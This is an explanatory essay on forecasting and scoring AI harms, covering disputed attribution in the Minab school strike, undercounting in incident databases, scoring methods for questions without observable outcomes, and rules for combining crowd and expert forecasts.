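Forecasters need to know in advance whether a question concerns the rate of harm or the total number of harmful conversations. Researchers estimated that chatbot use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, in which case predictions of safer chatbots and of more harmful conversations would both have been right. They gave this conclusion a probability of only 59 percent, and their estimates are rough because they applied OpenAI's figures for its own users to every chatbot.

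### Disputed causes

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths. Suppose forecasters had earlier estimated the probability that an "AI-driven event" would kill at least 50 people in 2026. The death toll at Minab exceeds that threshold, but it is unclear whether AI drove the strike.

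Bloomberg reported that Maven, an AI system that the US military uses in targeting, had recommended the school site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) repeats that report alongside the compatible view of David Petraeus, a retired general, that a person made the final decision.

Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays Bloomberg's finding that officials involved in an internal Pentagon review pointed to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline mentions only AI, although the officials pointed to three other causes and the Pentagon had not published the review.

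An official investigation into the Iran school strike began in March. Its findings had not been released when The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report about delays. Members of Congress called for their release in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The findings were still unpublished in late October.

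The resolution of the forecast therefore depends on what counts as "AI-driven":

| Possible rule | Does Minab count? |
| --- | --- |
| An AI system contributed to the event | Yes, if Bloomberg's report is right |
| An AI system acted without a human decision | No, if Petraeus is right |
| The event would not have happened without AI | Unknown |

Forecasts of AI harm are hard to score when people disagree about whether AI caused an event. A forecaster who gave a 70 percent chance would get a Brier score of 0.09 if the event counted and 0.49 if it didn't, where lower is better. Organisers can reduce such disputes by writing the rule for what counts before anyone makes a forecast, but a rule that is easy to apply may be uninformative. If any contribution from AI counts, a large share of military strikes could soon qualify as AI-driven, including many that would have happened anyway.

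### What reaches an incident database

Organisers could avoid judging each case themselves by using an incident database. The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system is "implicated", a low standard that Minab would probably meet. But a harm has to pass through six filters to enter such a database, as Mengesha and colleagues explain. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. It could fail at any stage:

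| Filter | What has to happen | How the credit-scoring harm could drop out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | The harm is noticeable | Each applicant sees a refusal but not the pattern |
| Attribution | Someone recognises AI as the cause | Applicants blame their own finances |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The lender replaces the model without studying its effects |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Nobody can afford to sue, and no journalist hears of it |
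| Capture | The database picks up the report | The report appears only in a small local newspaper |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The report describes a trend, not an incident |

Small differences at each filter compound into a large difference overall. If a harm has a 90 percent chance of passing each filter, it has a 53 percent chance of passing all six. If it has a 50 percent chance at each filter, its chance of passing all six is less than 2 percent.

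Incident databases are most likely to record sudden, dramatic harms, especially when they happen to English speakers with the means to complain. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car will almost certainly be recorded, while slow, diffuse harms to poor or remote communities probably won't be. Smart Check's bias is on record because its developers tested for it and journalists investigated, but many cities have neither kind of scrutiny.

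The AI Incident Database also depends on a small group of volunteers. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, 123 named contributors had supplied 84 percent of its 5,866 submissions. Most had come across a news article and sent it in.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger database that collects news stories automatically. It can count the same harm several times, because it may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 that matched their definition of chatbot-related self-harm in the United States, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. Anyone forecasting how many incidents the database will list therefore also has to predict how its software will group articles.

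It is also hard to tell from incident databases what happened. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 incidents and assumed the worst case when reports did not show whether anyone had been harmed. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the researchers coded the decision as wrong without knowing whether it was. Assuming the worst is a reasonable way to survey possible harms, but using it to score forecasts would favour forecasters who expect the worst.

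Companies could supply the missing details but seldom do. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that only 5.8 percent of new entries in the AI Incident Database had an official response from a developer or user of the system. There is also tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get fuller responses than individuals do. If so, harms to individuals will be harder to verify, even when they are in the database.

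New laws will fill few of these gaps. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but authorities don't have to publish those reports, and its definition of "serious" leaves out many harms. Laws in California and New York cover only a few leading developers and the most severe events.

### How missing records distort scores

Suppose 100 lenders use similar credit-scoring models, and 80 of the models penalise people from poor districts. A database lists only 5 of those 80. One forecaster gave each model an 80 percent chance of causing this harm, and another gave 5 percent. Checking the forecasts against the database would wrongly favour the second forecaster.

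| Forecast | Brier score using the true outcomes | Brier score using the database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.72 | 0.05 |

The better forecaster scores far worse when forecasts are checked against the database. That person may have lived in one of those districts and seen neighbours lose access to credit. An organiser who used these scores to choose forecasters would drop the person whose knowledge the crowd most needed. Anyone who learned from the scores would get better at predicting what journalists report, which is a different skill from predicting harm.

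The same problem affects comparisons between a diverse crowd and an expert panel. Experts who have read hundreds of recorded incidents know what kinds of harm get into databases. They could win for that reason alone, even if the crowd were better at predicting the harms that people suffer.

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children. They gave each incident up to two labels, one for the harm to individual children and one for the wider harm to society. A third of the incidents involved sexualised images or sexual exploitation. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79 incidents, and self-harm for 69. Some kinds of harm to individual children, including stigmatisation, desensitisation and anxiety, had no incidents.

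Children may have suffered a harm even if it has a count of zero. Dependence on a chatbot, for example, can build up privately for months without producing an event that anyone would report. Some harms are also missing from the counts because an incident can have only one label for the harm to the child. A girl whose classmates share a fake nude image of her may also be anxious, but a single label can't record both harms. The researchers may also have labeled some cases of anxiety as emotional distress, a separate label that they used 36 times.

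All the incidents reached the researchers through journalists, lawyers, regulators or other third parties, and none included a child's own account. The researchers warn that their counts do not show which harms are most common among children.

Careful readers can disagree about what an incident report shows. Two members of the team independently labelled a sample of 150 incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.73 on the type of harm and 0.67 on what had gone wrong, both below the usual threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions. They agreed less, at 0.58, on which incidents to flag as a plausible worst case because the reports did not confirm the harm.

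How an incident is labelled can decide whether a forecast counts as correct. In one case, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot. The researchers labelled the incident as loss of life, under physical harm, because that was the reported outcome. If the organiser scored forecasts by that label, a forecaster who had predicted psychological harm to teenagers would get no credit for this case.

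Some harms can be measured better. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are too private or widespread for incident reports to capture. An organiser could commission a survey before a system launches and tell forecasters which answers it will use to score them. If the evidence can't narrow the amount of harm to within a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues advise against estimating it. Organisers could cancel a question in such cases.

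Trends may be easier to score than totals. If a database includes 1 percent of cases every year and its count doubles, the harm has doubled too. But that share can rise when journalists become more interested in a subject, and then the count will rise even if the harm doesn't.

### Scoring without outcomes

When nobody can observe the outcome in time, organisers can compare forecasters' answers with other people's. Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed one such method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method rewards people for predicting others' answers accurately and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

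Suppose 40 percent of a crowd say that a model will discriminate, but the crowd expected only 25 percent to say so. A "yes" answer scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47 points. The "no" answer was less common than expected, so it scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. The bonus goes to the people who answered "yes", although most people answered "no".

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. People who believe the model will discriminate therefore expect that view to be more common than other people do. Under certain assumptions, including a large crowd whose members start with the same background beliefs, honest answers score highest on average. But honest answers can still be wrong. If everyone has read the same misleading news story, they can all score well for repeating it.

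Another method, reciprocal scoring, rewards people for predicting the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters. If both groups are trying to find the truth and have the same information, a person's best guess at the other group's median should be close to their best guess at the truth.

Scoring forecasters on how closely they match another group's forecast works badly for people who know something that group doesn't. Suppose a benefit claimant believes that a model has a 60 percent chance of causing hardship, but expects a panel of engineers to say 20 percent. If the engineers do say 20 percent, the claimant loses points for answering 60 and gets a perfect score for answering 20, so they have a reason to hide what they know.

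Organisers can also ask forecasters what a panel will conclude several years later, when more evidence is available. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel tried this with a question about whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. The blogger titotal explains how the Forecasting Research Institute confused three different questions:

| Question | Where it appeared |
| --- | --- |
| How likely is rapid progress? | Main text of the report |
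| How likely is it that panelists will choose "rapid"? | Footnote |
| What percentage of panelists will choose "rapid"? | The survey itself |

The experts' average answer was 23 percent, and the report originally presented it as the chance of rapid progress. But one person can give very different answers to these questions. Suppose someone believes that rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. They expect 90 percent of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average percentage they should expect is

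0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The survey used squared error, which makes 36 percent the best answer. Under absolute error, the best answer would have been 20 percent, because that is the more likely of the two results.

By the same calculation, someone who had the same expectations about the panel and answered 23 percent would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4 percent chance. Other respondents probably misread the question and gave their own probability of rapid progress, as one superforecaster later admitted doing, so nobody can now tell which belief the average of 23 percent represents.

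The institute defended the question's design. Panelists in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, so a forecast of progress itself has no agreed outcome to score, but anyone can count the panelists' votes. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that the error did not greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. titotal accepted both points and noted that the problem concerned only one of 18 questions, but recommended asking people directly what they believe, in addition to the question about the panel, which can be scored.

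A later panel has an advantage over reciprocal scoring because its members will have seen several more years of evidence, but they can still share a bias. If a panel of engineers in 2030 had to decide whether a credit-scoring model had harmed poor districts, they might rely on the same incomplete records as everyone else. A forecaster who expected them to overlook the harm would score higher than one who expected them to recognise it. Including people from those districts on the panel might help, but the score would still measure agreement with the panel.

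A formula that imitates a forecaster's judgements can also improve forecasts without anyone scoring them. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The researcher, Lewis Goldberg, built a formula for each clinician that imitated their judgements. The formulas almost always diagnosed new cases more accurately than the clinicians they imitated, because they removed the inconsistency in how people judge similar cases. Someone who forecasts harms for many similar AI systems might benefit from the same technique. But the formula would copy any consistent bias along with the forecaster's knowledge, and finding that bias would still require real outcomes.

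## How to combine crowds and experts

An organiser who has answers from both a crowd and an expert panel has to combine them into one forecast. Some rules give every person the same weight, so the larger group has more influence on the result. Others give more weight to people with good forecasting records, but few forecasters of AI harms have a record to judge. The organiser can also give the two groups different jobs.

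### Rules for turning many answers into one

Suppose five experts and twenty laypeople estimate the probability that a new welfare model will wrongly flag women at least 10 percent more often than men in its first year. The experts say 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent. Four laypeople say 5 percent, four say 10, four say 15, four say 20 and four say 50.

| Rule | Experts | Laypeople | All 25 people | Half the weight to each group |
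| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 70% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Median | 70% | 15% | 20% | 42.5% |
| Mean of log-odds | 72% | 16% | 24% | 42% |
| Mean of log-odds × 1.5 | 81% | 8% | 16% | 37% |

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). An organiser converts each forecast to log-odds, averages them and converts the result back to a probability. This method suits rare harms because it treats a step from 0.1 to 1 percent as a large change. If one person says 0.1 percent and another says 10 percent, the ordinary mean is about 5 percent, which almost ignores the lower forecast, while the log-odds mean is about 1 percent. But a single forecast of zero makes the combined forecast zero whatever the others are, so organisers have to set a minimum forecast. The method in the last row multiplies the average log-odds by 1.5, which pushes the combined forecast away from 50 percent.

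When all 25 people count equally, the experts have a fifth of the weight and every rule gives a forecast of 30 percent or less. The forecast also depends partly on the recruitment budget. If the organiser had recruited 100 laypeople with the same spread of answers, the mean would have fallen from 30 to 22 percent without any new information.

Giving each group a fixed share of the weight keeps the larger group from dominating the combined forecast. In an earlier example, the average of ten experts typically missed by 7.4 points, and the average of a thousand laypeople with correlated errors missed by 11. If everyone counts equally, the crowd has 99 percent of the weight and the combined forecast misses by 10.9 points. If each group gets half the weight, it misses by 6.6, which is better than the experts alone. The best split, with 69 percent of the weight on the experts, lowers the miss only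 to 6.1. These figures assume that neither group is biased and that the two groups' errors are unrelated. If both groups had read the same news, the crowd would add less.

Experts do not always deserve more weight than the crowd. American households foresaw the inflation surge of 2021–2022 while central bankers and other experts played it down, according to *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023). An organiser who gave households no weight would have missed that warning.

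### When to push the average outward

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) uses a coin example to explain why an average can be too cautious. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, and two forecasters each see one flip, which comes up heads. Each correctly puts the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, they have two pieces of evidence between them, and the best combined forecast is 4/5, which is higher than any average of their answers.

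The forecasts are identical in both cases, so to decide how far to push, an organiser also needs to know how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) cites evidence that the push matters more when forecasters draw on more varied information. A crowd with many separate sources therefore justifies a larger push than a crowd that has read the same three news stories. In the welfare example, the push moves the combined forecast of all 25 people from 24 to 16 percent, even further from the experts' forecast. This makes sense only if the laypeople had separate reasons for doubting that the model would discriminate.

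Pushing a forecast away from 50 percent can also move it in the wrong direction when the event is rare. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) gives the example of rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where everyone might agree that it rains on 10 percent of days. Suppose two forecasters have separate evidence of rain, and each raises the probability to 20 percent. Together their evidence implies about 36 percent. Doubling the average log-odds, which gave the right answer for the coin, would lower the forecast to 6 percent, because 20 percent is below 50. The forecast should instead move away from the shared starting point of 10 percent.

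Many AI harms are rare. If forecasters start from a base rate of 1 percent and several of them find separate reasons to say 5 percent, an organiser who pushes their average towards zero will understate the risk they were warning about. Forecasters may not agree on a base rate for a new kind of harm, and in that case it is safer to leave the average unadjusted.

### Small crowds of good forecasters

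If some people are reliably better forecasters than others, an organiser can keep only the best few, but they are hard to identify. The Wall Street Journal named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of about 50 economists for the second half of 2005. Over the next six months, Sohn ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation.

*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) tested whether averaging several top performers works better than trusting one. It used 40 sets of laboratory estimates of quantities such as temperatures and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators. The table shows each method's error as a share of the average individual's error. The figures for small crowds are averages across crowds of two to ten people.

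| Whose answer to use | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone's average | 63% | 79% |
| Best person in the last round | 88% | 85% |
| Best person over all earlier rounds | 75% | 90% |
| Small crowd, chosen on the last round | 66% | 74% |
| Small crowd, chosen on all earlier rounds | 58% | 76% |

Small crowds clearly beat the single best performer. Their advantage over the average of everyone's forecasts was modest, and it was statistically clear only when economists were chosen on their latest results, in which case averaging the top three was enough to show it. In the article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, Soll describes a similar result from the published version of the research, in which the ten economists with the best records over the previous five quarters were more accurate than the whole panel.

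People are not very good at choosing such groups by hand. Mannes and colleagues let 80 students decide, over 24 rounds, which of 11 economists to rely on for forecasts of an interest rate. Students who had to choose between one economist and the average of all 11 picked one economist 80 percent of the time. Those who could pick any group often picked just two economists. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by averaging all 11 economists in every round.

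A select crowd can be large. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri studied fantasy soccer, a game in which participants pick real players and earn points when those players do well. Each week, each participant names one player as captain, whose points count double. The researchers ranked 61,635 participants by their experience and their results in earlier seasons, then calculated how many points the most popular captain would have earned over the 2012–13 season.

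The whole crowd's most popular choice earned about 280 points, compared with 212 for a typical individual. The most popular choice among the top-ranked participants earned more than 300, whether the group had a handful of members or 10,000, even though 93 percent of those 10,000 people scored below 300 on their own. Voting helped even the skilled participants, but including less skilled voters reduced the gain.

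Goldstein and colleagues also show that adding people who know something can make a vote less accurate. In their model, the best person picks the right one of two options 80 percent of the time. Each additional person is slightly less accurate than the one before, but everyone does better than a coin toss. A majority vote is most accurate with 61 people. As the group grows into the thousands, the vote eventually becomes less accurate than the best person alone, because people who know almost nothing outnumber those who know a lot.

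Another reason to keep a voting group small is that larger groups do worse on questions that most members get wrong. In *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016), Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute and colleagues modelled panels that face mostly easy questions and a few hard ones, and found that five to seven members often did better than more. Suppose each member is right 80 percent of the time on easy questions and 40 percent on hard ones, and a fifth of the questions are hard. A very large group gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong, so it scores 80 percent. A group of five scores about 82 percent because its majority is sometimes right on the hard questions.

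Choosing forecasters by their results may favour different people from choosing them by their credentials. *Wanted*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias about the forecasting project DAGGRE, reports that most of the value came from a few dozen of the project's thousands of participants. They were not necessarily the people an organiser would have chosen from CVs.

### Weighting people by what they add

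Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measure how much each person improves the crowd's forecasts, because someone who repeats what everyone else says may be accurate without improving them. They score the crowd's average forecast with and without that person, and take the mean difference over all the questions the person answered. People who make the crowd worse get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to how much they help.

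Budescu and Chen tested the method on 104 yes-or-no questions about current events, using 420 volunteers who each answered at least ten of them. They calculated the weights for each question from the other questions. On their scale, perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50 percent scores 75.

| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Weights based on contribution | 88.3 |
| Equal weights for the 220 or so people with positive contributions | 86.5 |
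| Equal weights for all 420 people | 83.7 |
| Weights based on past accuracy, top 220 people | 80.1 |
| Weights based on past accuracy, all 420 people | 77.4 |

Weighting forecasters by their contribution closed about 28 percent of the gap between the simple average and a perfect score. Most of that gain came from choosing which forecasters to keep, and the rest from giving the better ones more weight. The method also beat the simple average on 71 of 90 later questions, though it did worse overall on the 16 about the economy.

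Weighting people by past accuracy did worse than equal weights, which is surprising because Mannes and colleagues did well by choosing people that way. Budescu and Chen point out that forecasters tend to be right or wrong together, so it is hard to tell from their individual scores who knows more. The volunteers also chose which questions to answer, so some may have scored well by picking easy ones. Measuring each person's contribution is less prone to this problem, because it compares the crowd with and without that person on the same question.

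The method can also keep someone whose own forecasts are poor. Suppose four people give one harm a 30 percent chance and another a 10 percent chance. Suppose also that a fifth person gives them 90 and 80 percent, and only the first harm occurs.

| | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Each of the first four people | 0.25 |
| Fifth person | 0.325 |
| Average forecast of the first four | 0.25 |
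| Average forecast of all five | 0.197 |

The fifth person is less accurate than each of the others and than someone who always says 50 percent. But adding that person's forecasts improves the average, because the others' forecasts were far too low for the harm that occurred. In real data on European inflation, Budescu and Chen found 15 such forecasters out of 76, who improved the crowd on average despite scoring worse than someone who gave every range of inflation the same probability. Some helped in certain years but not in others, perhaps because they relied on signs that predicted inflation only for a time.

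The small example also shows how the method can fail. Removing any one of the first four people would improve the average slightly, so all four have negative contributions. The method would drop them and keep only the fifth person, who has the worst score. This failure is much less likely with hundreds of people and many questions, but the method is unsuitable for a dozen forecasters and a handful of outcomes.

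### Combining answers without a track record

All of these methods select people using questions with known outcomes, which are scarce for AI harms. Mannes and colleagues needed people's earlier errors, Goldstein and colleagues needed scores from past seasons, and Budescu and Chen needed outcomes to measure each person's contribution.

In *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, Huang, Broomell and Golman estimated how many past forecasts per person are needed before weights are more trustworthy than a simple average. They used forecasts by eight or nine professional economists from a European Central Bank survey. For weights based on everyone's accuracy and correlations, about 32 past forecasts per person were needed for inflation and 48 for unemployment. For contribution weights, fewer than 32 were needed for inflation and at least 40 for unemployment.

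A panel that resolved one question about AI harm each month would need almost three years to reach 32 resolved questions, and the systems in use would have changed greatly by then. Huang and colleagues also left out the crisis years of 2008 and 2009, so a fast-changing field might need records of more than 32 questions.

Combining AI models is easier, because a model can answer many past questions. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes combining AI forecasters using weights learned from earlier forecasts, on both the probability and log-odds scales.

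An organiser could choose forecasters by their records on another subject, as forecasting projects do when they recruit superforecasters, but it is uncertain how well skill transfers. In the study by Budescu and Chen, people who improved the crowd's forecasts on political questions tended to improve them on military ones too. But among professional forecasters of the European economy, 41 percent improved the crowd's forecasts of either inflation or growth and worsened its forecasts of the other. If skill does not always transfer between forecasting inflation and forecasting growth, a good record on elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting discrimination by a welfare model.

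Some methods need no record. *A solution to the single question crowd wisdom problem* proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. In the earlier example, where more people than expected said that a model would discriminate, the rule would choose "yes" even though most people voted "no". People with specialist knowledge often expect to be outvoted because they know that others lack it, while people without it tend to assume that most others agree with them.

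The rule could find the right answer when only a minority knows it, but not if that minority is tiny. If only the 2 percent of the crowd who claim benefits say "yes" and everyone else guesses that 5 percent will, the rule picks "no". *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* extends the idea to numerical estimates. A simple average gives too much weight to information that everyone shares, so the paper uses people's predictions of one another's answers to weight the estimates.

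### Dividing the work

Instead of combining everyone's probabilities, an organiser could ask each group for what it is best placed to supply. For a new welfare model, the work might go like this:

1. A broad crowd, with extra places for benefit claimants, lists possible harms and explains how each could happen.
2. Editors merge duplicates and turn each harm into a question with a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome.
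3. Skilled forecasters read the crowd's explanations and estimate the probabilities.
4. The crowd rates how bad each harm would be, without seeing the probabilities.

This full design is a proposal that nobody appears to have run on AI harms and checked against what happened. Researchers have tried parts of it separately, such as the crowd's lists in *AHA!* and the superforecasters' probabilities in *ForecastBench*.

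Some knowledge could be wasted if claimants only describe harms and forecasters only estimate probabilities. A claimant who knows that a two-week delay usually means borrowing from relatives can help estimate how many wrongly flagged people will fall into debt. Forecasters would lose this detail if the editors passed on only the heading "financial harm". Claimants could also give probabilities, which the organiser could publish separately or include in the combined forecast with a fixed weight.

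The closest trial of dividing work between crowds and experts was about responses to harm. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) had laypeople each read three short stories about generative AI damaging the news and suggest four responses to each story, naming who should act and what they should do. The researchers cleaned and merged the suggestions into 228 proposals, such as having schools promote healthy use of generative AI. A second group of laypeople rated how much they agreed with the proposals and how urgent they were. A language model summarised the results for policymakers, and an expert checked the summaries.

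Even in this trial, experts had a good deal of control over what the public considered. The researchers first ranked types of harm by people's ratings, giving severity the most weight. One of them, a specialist in regulation, then replaced three of the top ten (changing job roles, clickbait and political opinion monopolies) with harms that seemed easier to address through policy. The replacements may have been sensible, but a harm can matter a great deal to the public even if no policy would easily fix it. The trial measured agreement and priorities, so it can't show whether the harms were likely or whether the responses would work.

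Software could help the forecasters in the third step by finding precedents. *RiskLens* matches new AI products against 2,034 past incidents by comparing the wording of their descriptions and features such as the technology, field of use and intended users. For an email marketing tool, it found a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler program that compared only the wording returned a case in which Amazon's Alexa had proposed a dangerous physical challenge.

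GPT-4o chose RiskLens's matches over the simpler program's in 86 percent of 246 comparisons. But RiskLens was trained on GPT-4o's relevance ratings, so the two may apply the same standard of relevance. A member of the research team checked 50 comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o in 86 percent of them. Nobody tested whether the products went on to cause the harms in the matched incidents, so the tool has not been shown to improve forecasts.

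Twenty-one people with AI experience also tested RiskLens by planning a risk assessment before and after using it. They rated their second plans higher on all 11 measures, including quality and confidence. There was no comparison group, so they might have given the same ratings after spending the time thinking without the tool. Their criticism may have been their most useful contribution. They wanted matches to take account of vulnerable groups, local laws and existing safeguards, and the developers added 13 such features. The revised version won 91 percent of its comparisons, but the developers had also changed the judging criteria, so the higher figure does not prove that the matches improved.

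A fairer test would give RiskLens only the incidents recorded before a product's launch and then check which harms followed.

### The case for taking part

Affected people may deserve a role even if they don't make forecasts more accurate. Barnett and colleagues argue that deciding what counts as a harm, and what to do about it, is partly political, yet experts and companies make most of these decisions. Companies also profit from the systems they assess. Including the public could bring policy closer to what people want and build trust. Benefit claimants have a further reason to be heard, because they will lose their payments if the model is wrong.

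The case for participation does not depend on forecasting skill. If it did, a city could dismiss its claimants as soon as a panel of superforecasters, or an AI model, produced better probabilities. People who defend participation therefore have their own reason to keep that case separate from claims about accuracy.

The separation also helps keep people from mistaking a large consultation for an accurate forecast. A developer might announce that it consulted 1,000 people and that they put the risk of discrimination at 5 percent. Consulting that many people may make the decision more legitimate, but it is not evidence that 5 percent is right, because a large crowd can share a bias.

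Accuracy and fairness can also require different groups. A sample that mirrors the population might include only 20 claimants in 1,000 people, too few to change the average much, although they would bear most of the harm. An organiser who makes claimants half of the group will hear more from the people at risk, but has to reweight the answers to estimate an overall rate.

Consulting people also doesn't give them power over the decision. Amsterdam, for example, overrode the advice of its Participation Council. A city that wants participation to affect its decisions could say in advance which ones the council can block, and publish its reasons whenever it overrules the council on the others.
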